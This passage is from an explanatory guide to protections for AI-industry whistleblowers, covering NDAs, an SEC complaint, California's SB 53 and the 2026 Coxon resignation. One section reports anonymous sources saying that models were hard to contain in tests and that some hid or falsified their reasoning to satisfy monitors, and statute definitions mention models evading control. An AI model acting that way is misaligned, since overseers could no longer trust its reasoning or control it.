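One or more anonymous whistleblowers also reported the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to its chair on 1 July 2024, and the letter became public on 13 July. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements themselves secret and give up the rewards the government pays successful whistleblowers.

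The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI had already begun changing its terms, but that might not have protected it. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording.

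Senator Charles Grassley followed up on 1 August with a letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024). He asked for the revised agreements, the number of times staff had requested permission to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation since 2023. He also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. The reported events closely resemble the skipped-test example.

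No finding or penalty from the complaint is publicly known. The SEC often keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public outcome does not show whether it investigated or whether the agreements were lawful.

### Terms that US law restricts

American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, a principle called freedom of contract. They sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a whistleblower on public policy grounds, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, but a worker can't easily predict when they will. A few rules give more certainty.

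SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding another person's contact with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it covers only securities violations. The researcher in the skipped-test example could rely on it if the company had told investors that it completed all eight weeks of testing. Without such a misleading statement, the rule would probably not help.

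The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from civil and criminal liability for revealing a trade secret if they disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A researcher who suspected fraud could therefore show test records to a lawyer. The immunity does not cover giving them to a journalist or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

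Labour law also limits what an employer can demand in a severance agreement. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board decided that an employer breaks the law merely by offering terms that make employees broadly give up their right to discuss working conditions and act together. The decision concerned both confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. It gives most managers little protection because the underlying statute excludes them, and a later board can overturn it. It also might not protect an employee who warns that a model is dangerous to the public, since that warning might not count as discussing working conditions.

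Forced arbitration is generally enforceable unless a statute forbids it. California's SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, and the proposed federal AWPA would stop employers from making workers waive its protections or agree in advance to arbitration.

### Why a doubtful clause still deters

A contract can keep people quiet even if a court would probably refuse to enforce it. Suppose a departing employee has $1.7 million in equity and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company could lawfully cancel it. Refusing to sign has an expected cost of $170,000, before any legal fees, while signing costs no money. Many people would also pay to avoid a small chance of losing most of their savings. An employee with seven days to decide might not find a lawyer who could estimate the odds.

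Secrecy made it harder for departing employees to judge the risk of losing their vested equity if they refused to sign. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and knowing this would have reassured people who were thinking of refusing. But former employees who had signed could not discuss the agreement, so those leaving had difficulty learning what had happened to others. The public also could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

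Some people keep promises even if a court would not enforce them. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's release and later founded the AI evaluation group METR, has written that financial penalties never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for honouring what she signed so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She also thought that NDAs and companies' informal power over researchers did more to suppress criticism than non-disparagement terms. If Barnes is right, OpenAI's changes in 2024 removed only part of the pressure not to criticise the company.

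A few whistleblowers break their NDAs despite the legal risk. Christopher Wylie did so to reveal how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal calls him one of the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability this way, and credits his disclosures with triggering federal inquiries. His case shows that NDAs do not always prevent disclosure, but we cannot tell from it how many others kept quiet.

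### What confidentiality protects

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are enough to run a copy of it. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and methods by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

Secrecy can also protect the public. A safety researcher may know which prompts get a model to help with a biological weapon, or which flaw would let an attacker steal its weights. Publishing either could cause the harm the researcher wants to prevent.

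These arguments support narrow NDAs much better than they support OpenAI's old exit terms. An NDA already covers weights and dangerous instructions, so a ban on criticism adds no protection for them. A very broad NDA also hides facts that would be of little use to an attacker. It helps leave AI companies in sole control of what the public learns about safety incidents, a problem Nolan (2026) raised in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

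In the skipped-test example, the researcher could say that testing lasted three weeks instead of eight and name the general risks that nobody had measured, without publishing any test prompts. Someone judging whether the missing tests mattered might need the technical details, but the researcher could give those in confidence to an official or another expert who could keep them secure.

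## Taking a concern outside: advisers, officials and the press

Outside the company, a careful worker might start with a private adviser, then consider a disclosure escrow, an official, a journalist and finally a public statement. Each step usually reveals the facts to more people, and the worker cannot undo the disclosure. Some workers may go outside first because they distrust the company's own channels, as some of AIWI's respondents did.

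### Advice before disclosure

An employee usually starts with a lawyer who represents them and not the company. The safety researcher in the skipped-test example can tell this lawyer everything, because the lawyer has a duty to keep it confidential. The lawyer can explain what the researcher's contracts forbid and who the researcher can report to with legal protection. But copying test records to a personal account may break the NDA even if nobody else sees them, and the employer may learn from an email sent on a work laptop that the researcher is looking for a lawyer.

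Few lawyers could judge whether three weeks of testing was enough. AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant for such questions. An insider sends a question anonymously, without confidential details, and AIWI looks for independent experts who can answer it. The product engineer, who knows only that a date moved, might ask how often the later weeks of a test programme reveal something new. The answer could show whether the worry is serious. But leaving out details to protect the engineer may make the answer vague, and an expert who knows the field might still guess which company the question came from.

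Other organisations help people who have already decided to act. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit law firm, represented Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's internal research to regulators, Congress and the press in 2021. The Signals Network provides legal support, housing and mental health care, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. Housing may matter less to well-paid engineers than to an evaluator working for a contractor, who could need it quickly after losing a job.

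Psst, a nonprofit for technology and government workers, runs an escrow and gives free legal, strategic and media advice. Semafor reported that it had five employees and a network of lawyers. Some of the lawyers work for free, and others work on contingency, taking a share of any money the client wins. Contingency suits a dismissed worker, who may be able to collect damages, but it is of little use to a researcher who still has a job and only wants somebody to finish the tests.

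### How Psst's escrow works

The three witnesses in the skipped-test example may all be unwilling to speak first. A disclosure escrow lets each of them write down what happened without yet accusing anyone. It is an outside store that holds a worker's account and releases it only on agreed conditions.

Three women founded Psst, two of them in the United States and one in Britain, and it began taking submissions on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to CJR (2025), a magazine about journalism. One founder, Amber Scorah, had earlier helped technology workers and others to publish their stories. Harvard's ASML, a university laboratory that designed some of the software, describes a process with four steps:

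1. The worker writes an account and deposits it in Psst's "digital safe". Psst encrypts the account and the worker's contact details, and asks some screening questions first.
2. The system checks that the worker really is an insider.
3. The account stays in encrypted storage, where nobody can read it early.
4. When enough other people have deposited accounts about the same company and subject, the system unlocks them together for review.

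The first step depends on the worker's own precautions. Psst tells people not to use a work computer, phone, network or VPN (an encrypted connection that may run through the employer). Even a personal phone can expose them if it has a workplace app.

It is hard to check that someone is an insider without exposing their identity. A company email address would prove it, but would also reveal the person's name. Harvard's ASML points out that signing in through Facebook or writing from Gmail gives personal information to the login provider or the recipient. The laboratory therefore built separate verification tools for Psst, and tools for matching accounts.

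It is less clear who can read a deposit before a match. Nobody can in ASML's design, but when Time profiled Psst, its co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, still took part in matching. Gibson had sketched a version in which secure language models would compare deposits, "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match". A worker who cares about this difference may want to ask Psst which version it is running before depositing anything.

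Suppose the safety researcher deposits a list of the tests that never ran, and the product engineer deposits an account of how the launch date moved. Neither account proves much alone, because the researcher may not know why managers stopped the testing and the engineer may not know what the remaining tests would have covered. Together they show that testing ended early because a competitor was about to launch. Psst needs only two related deposits for a match, so these could be enough, but the system would have to connect the missing tests to the changed launch date. It might also overlook the evaluator, who could reasonably name the contractor as the employer instead of the AI company.

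The main danger is that no match ever comes. The company could launch the model while the researcher's account sits in storage. Escrow protects the first person to report a concern, but it also delays their report. A match doesn't guarantee anonymity either when only three people know about the skipped tests. Time adds that companies can divide information among teams, install monitoring software and use AI to look for unusual staff behaviour. If only one small team knows a fact, there may be nobody else to match with.

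Even so, an escrow could attract people who would not call a regulator. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, values Psst partly because people can deposit small pieces of information without becoming full whistleblowers. A worker who doesn't want to wait for a match can ask Psst's lawyers for help.

### Officials and legislators

A regulator may be able to demand records that no adviser or journalist could get. The researcher would give the regulator a dated account of the decision, and probably documents, and the officials handling the case would normally learn the researcher's name. A lawyer can sometimes act as an intermediary, as Stephen Kohn did for the anonymous whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. Their complaint later became public without their names. Anything written to an official may eventually reach the employer.

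A worker may also choose the wrong agency. The SEC, for example, has no general power to decide how long a company should test a model. Even the right agency may take years, leaving the worker unsure whether anyone read the report.

Legislators can summon witnesses and change the law, but they usually can't stop a launch. They also have less reason than regulators to keep a newsworthy account private, so the worker should agree with them beforehand on how they may use it. Before a hearing in October 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited current and former AI employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

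### Journalists

A journalist can publish within days and needs no legal authority over the company. The worker might hand over documents or only describe what happened. SecureDrop, a system run by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, lets sources contact reporters anonymously. More often the reporter agrees not to print the source's name but knows who the source is, which makes the story easier to check.

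Colleagues may recognise an unnamed source. The New York Times reported two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring without naming them, but the executives who had received their emails already knew who wrote them. The worker also can't control what the story emphasises. A careful account of which tests never ran could end up under a headline about a company hiding a dangerous model, a claim that nobody in the example knows to be true.

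### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

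Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted their fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but felt it had to win the race because it expected nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that he appealed mainly to other researchers, whom he asked to "call for different conditions" instead of continuing their work because AI was coming anyway.

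The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September. By the same count, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. One person can account for several views on X, but the gap is too large for repeat views to explain.

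paddo argues that the thread spread because Anthropic staff publicly agreed with it. That may be part of the reason. But the posts also came weeks after the companies had admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems, and The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the first one appeared. The press had clearly had advance notice. This is normal for someone who wants attention, and it doesn't make the warning less sincere.

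Coxon was warning about a risk more than reporting a violation. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His posts did not identify a missing test or broken promise that an investigator could check. The closest they came to inside information was his account of executives' private fears.

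According to the interview, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. His decision to leave before his shares vested is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press. It later gave CBS a statement about having some of the industry's strongest safeguards, paddo reports. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (research on making models pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI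 could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another research lead, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

These replies supported the claim that people inside AI companies are afraid, but they could not show that the fear is justified. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay on pacing AI development published a day earlier, he had written that pacing did not mean halting training. He and Coxon therefore agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon was not solely responsible for the change in tone. Axios noted that days before the resignation, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said that AI was entering a frightening phase.

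Others attacked Coxon. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes false statements about how long he had worked at Anthropic and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Friendly coverage also contained mistakes. The headline on the Associated Press story in Fortune described what he saw in three years "at the lab", although he had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

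Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, defended Coxon from these attacks but rejected his forecast. He considered Coxon a useful witness to what staff at the two companies think, but thought some of his claims were speculative or outside his expertise. That is a sensible way to read the posts, because three years of pretraining research would teach someone a great deal about how fast models improve and what colleagues say to each other, but would not make them an authority on whether humanity survives.

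### The reaction in Congress

American lawmakers responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI staff, and those who responded included some who rarely spoke about AI regulation, according to *AI could kill all humans* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

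Much less happened straight away. The House of Representatives had four working days left before the November elections, and Solender found no sign that its Republican leaders saw the matter as pressing. Members proposed a special session, a select committee and several bills, but some of this work had already begun. Cruz mentioned legislation he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it for some time. One senior Democrat, who asked not to be named, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

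### Testimony in New York

Menin asked Coxon to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, and Chen listed Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, among the other witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed to. The Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had ignored its requests.

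Coxon told the Council that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later". He said this might work for a photo-sharing app but not for technology as powerful as AI. He thought people would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also said AI could bring tremendous benefits.

Menin then asked the companies' representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the exact figure didn't matter, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But Dwyer had publicly stated a demanding standard, which OpenAI's staff can now quote when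 they think a training run fails to meet it.

A hearing can bring out answers like that because company representatives have to respond in front of their critics. It also leaves a record. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers and just over ten hours of proceedings. The Council was considering several bills, including one to give whistleblowers a share of fines, but a city has limited power over how a company in California trains its models.

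### The anonymous accounts of November 2026

On 24 November, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

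Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Employees at several companies felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes what the sources said about the models.

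These accounts are closer to reports of specific events than Coxon's posts were. Someone with access to the test records could check whether a model hid its reasoning in a test. Readers of the article don't know which model it was, how often it happened or how many of the sources saw it themselves. The sources were "familiar with the internal debates", and some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies. The two dozen sources could also have heard about the same few incidents from one another. With so many sources, invention is very unlikely, but their accounts don't amount to two dozen separate observations or show what share of employees agree.

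### Giving a name or withholding it

Because Coxon's name was public, people could check his career and his shares and question him in public, and colleagues could say whether he was right. Hostile strangers could also attack him. He could bear this partly because he had already resigned and had other equity, whereas an evaluator at a contractor might have no savings and no other job offer.

Hubinger and Marks used their names while still working at Anthropic, but they were endorsing a general fear that their chief executive shared, and Hubinger defended the company's efforts in the same post. Their example is weak evidence that current staff can speak freely. An employee who named a particular launch and the manager who rushed it would take a much greater risk.

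Anonymity makes it easier for people who still have access to talk to reporters. Coxon could describe only what he knew up to September, while some of the sources in November were discussing models that the companies were still testing. But readers can't assess anonymous sources themselves, so they have to trust the reporter's judgement. A source might exaggerate or have a grudge, and the company can't easily answer an allegation that leaves out the details.

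A worker can raise a concern without going public by giving their name and evidence to a lawyer, regulator or journalist, who can check the evidence and keep the name from everyone else. This works best when the claim rests on records. If the safety researcher can show an official the original eight-week plan and the test logs, it hardly matters who supplied them. Coxon had no such records to show. He was asking people to trust his judgement about where the industry was heading, and they would have had little reason to trust an anonymous account making the same forecast.

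## Protection under California law

Most employees who work on frontier models are in California, according to LawAI, so California's employment law matters more to them than any other state's. The state's general whistleblower law is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and SB 53 added special rules for AI companies on 1 January 2026. Neither law expressly protects a worker who reports concerns to a journalist.

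### The general law

Section 1102.5 applies to employees in every industry. According to the text on Casemine, a legal database, employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation, so they are still protected if they make an honest and reasonable mistake about the law.

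The law applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters to safety researchers. It also bars an employer from punishing someone because the employer believes they might make a report, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's guidance *Whistleblower Protections*. If the company in the skipped-test example dismissed the product engineer because it wrongly suspected they were about to call the authorities, the engineer could still have a claim.

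Section 1102.5 has two large gaps for AI workers. It excludes independent contractors, and it generally protects employees only when they report a suspected breach of law. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice that a California university gives its staff, also lists reports of unsafe working conditions, but this covers only employees' own health and safety. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company released the model anyway and broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government.

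### How SB 53 widened the general law

SB 53 gave employees more to report under section 1102.5 by creating new legal duties for AI companies. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about how they follow the plan, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

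Any employee may report a suspected breach of these duties, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. If a company promised eight weeks of testing in its framework, stopping after three could now break the law.

However, companies write their own frameworks. If a company promises "appropriate" testing, its staff have much less to report than if it names each test. A company can also change its framework, although it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

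SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, need a framework.

In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose revenue probably puts it in the large category too. The basic threshold is based on computing power rather than what a model can do, so a company that trained a dangerous model more efficiently could fall outside SB 53 altogether.

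### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger without suspecting any breach of law. The danger must be "specific and substantial", threaten public health or safety, and result from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

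- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out many serious harms. A model that helped a terrorist use conventional explosives would not qualify, and neither would one that harmed hundreds of people in separate incidents. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form.

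This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI thinks courts may have to decide whether the definition covers everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team.

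A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees may not realize that a compliance officer who does not manage them, and whose job does not cover these risks, might not be a permitted recipient for reports of dangers that break no law. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also points out that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress.

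### The anonymous channel and secrecy contracts

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused by the reporter. The safety researcher's concern would therefore reach the board even if Compliance thought it unimportant. OpenAI's written policy does not guarantee this.

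An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the reporting channel, but is protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report.

Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice in every workplace and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. The product engineer might never receive a notice, because this duty applies only to covered employees.

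SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by that law or by section 1102.5. The researcher's NDA therefore could not lawfully stop a report to the Attorney General, but the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets would still not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents the reports it protects but does not mention contracts, so an engineer relying on that section alone would be less certain whether a broad NDA could lawfully stop a report.

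### What a worker can claim

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court may order the company to pay their legal fees if they win. Once the worker has shown that the report contributed to the retaliation, SB 53 puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer. Before the case ends, the worker can ask for a temporary order against the company, which could matter a great deal to someone whose shares are about to vest. The worker must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal.

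The remedies the worker would receive are less clear. Luskin criticises SB 53 for still allowing arbitration agreements and for not spelling out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, though LawAI expects damages to be available. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and a dismissed worker may also be able to bring California's older court-made claim for wrongful discharge.

LawAI puts California's maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The statute reserves its penalties of up to $1 million for large developers that break its transparency duties, such as the duty to follow their own framework, and does not list retaliation among those violations. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note to employers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions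 these larger penalties alongside the whistleblower rules.

### The three witnesses to the skipped tests

The table assumes that the company is a large frontier developer and that California law governs the witnesses' jobs.

| Witness | If stopping the tests broke the company's framework | If it broke no law but created a catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protection under section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Protection under SB 53 |
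| Product engineer | Protection under section 1102.5 | No protection under either law |
| Outside evaluator | No protection under SB 53; perhaps some under section 1102.5 against the contractor | No protection under either law |

Even the researcher would struggle to report a danger that broke no law. A lack of test results does not by itself establish a "specific and substantial" danger. The researcher's case would be much stronger if the first three weeks had shown that the model could help with biological weapons and the cancelled tests were meant to measure how much. Reporting a breach of the framework would be easier, because the researcher could compare the published promise with the test logs.

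The framework is public, so the engineer could make the same comparison. But someone who knows only that a date moved might not have reasonable cause to believe the company broke its promise, and would need to find out more first.

The evaluator is in the worst position. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, but SB 53 protects only employees. Section 1102.5 would apply to the contractor, as the evaluator's employer, and its wording does not require the suspected breach to be the employer's own. The section might therefore help if the contractor fired the evaluator for calling the Attorney General, but it would not stop the AI company from cancelling the contract. The evaluator could also argue that the AI company was a joint employer, a possibility Greenberg Traurig raises with its clients.

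### Did the late amendments empty the law?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Its reporters found that dozens of lines in the bill changed between 2 and 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, confirms that the amendments removed contractors and limited some types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. It attributes these changes to opponents' concerns. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors.

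Critics concluded that the remaining protection was of little real use. Luskin called the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a worker would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The Public Press reported that employees were protected only if they predicted a catastrophe or reported a safety problem that had already caused injury or death. Its comparison table lists reports made before harm as "not protected".

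SB 53 lets covered employees report a "foreseeable and material risk" before anyone gets hurt, so the table is wrong on this point. Actual harm appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which the law uses to decide which employees are covered, not what they may report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told the Public Press that he thought it applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports him. Employees also need only reasonable cause, not proof. But Rosenberg is right that workers must guess whether a court would agree that a danger was large enough, and they may lose their jobs before they find out.

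Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He said protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took AI companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. The trade-secret argument is a weak reason to exclude evaluators from reporting to the Attorney General. SB 53 keeps covered employees' reports out of public records, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing those reports on. The legislature could have treated evaluators' reports the same way.

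Wiener also called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports about practices that break no law. This protection was new for AI companies in California, but the Public Press found similar provisions in federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, all of which also cover contractors.

The claim that these protections are illusory is too broad, because SB 53 gives safety staff a right that section 1102.5 did not and adds to the breaches that every employee can report. But the claim is fair for evaluators, and for ordinary employees who learn of a dangerous but lawful decision.

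### The first year

The public can't yet tell how many people have used SB 53. The Attorney General must start publishing annual, anonymised information about covered employees' reports on 1 January 2027. That information will leave out reports the Attorney General has not reviewed, and may miss reports by engineers and other staff who rely on section 1102.5.

Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality when workers report to officials, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

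The state was not fully prepared when the law took effect. Early in 2026, the lawyers Gray and Noveroske wrote that California's Office of Emergency Services had not released its system for companies to report critical safety incidents and was offering contact details in the meantime. It is also unclear what officials would do if warned of a danger that breaks no law. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course.

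A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about the risks of AI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). His case is unlikely to test SB 53 because he was fired in September 2025, more than three months before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Even under SB 53, Kim might have had to argue that his job made him a covered employee. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that he led work on research tools and, by his own account, was a prominent advocate for safety inside the company, but advocating for safety does not make someone a covered employee.

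### New York and Illinois

Some AI workers outside California have wider protection. New York's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The San Francisco Public Press reported that when New York passed its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, it relied on this protection instead of copying California's. According to LawAI, the whistleblower law also covers contractors and can apply when the danger threatens only one person.

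Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. In either state, the product engineer could report a dangerous but lawful launch without having to prove that safety was part of the job.

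## Protection under US federal law and pending bills

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI safety. It has generally protected private-sector workers one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, often after a scandal. A safety researcher who wants federal protection therefore has to show that the concern falls under a law about something else, such as securities fraud or government contracts. Several proposals would change this. The most developed is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or AWPA, which Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025.

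### Laws about investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Bloomberg Government notes that this can include staff at companies with AI products. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC. It could apply if a company broke securities law when marketing its AI or seeking investors, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers people who report to a supervisor.

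In the skipped-test example, the researcher's protection would depend on what the company told shareholders, and hardly at all on how dangerous the model was. Neither law would protect a report that said only that the tests had stopped early. But if the company were publicly traded and had told investors that the model had completed eight weeks of testing, the researcher, who has the test logs, could reasonably believe that the statement was false and that investors would care. A general claim to take safety seriously would probably be too vague, and a company that told investors nothing about testing might not have misled anyone.

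Now that Anthropic is a public company, its staff can use Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections. Google DeepMind's American staff can too, because its parent company is listed. Workers at subsidiaries did not always have this protection. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the worker's direct employer was a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. The evaluator might therefore have a claim if the contractor fired them for reporting that a listed AI company had lied to its shareholders.

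### Laws about industries and government work

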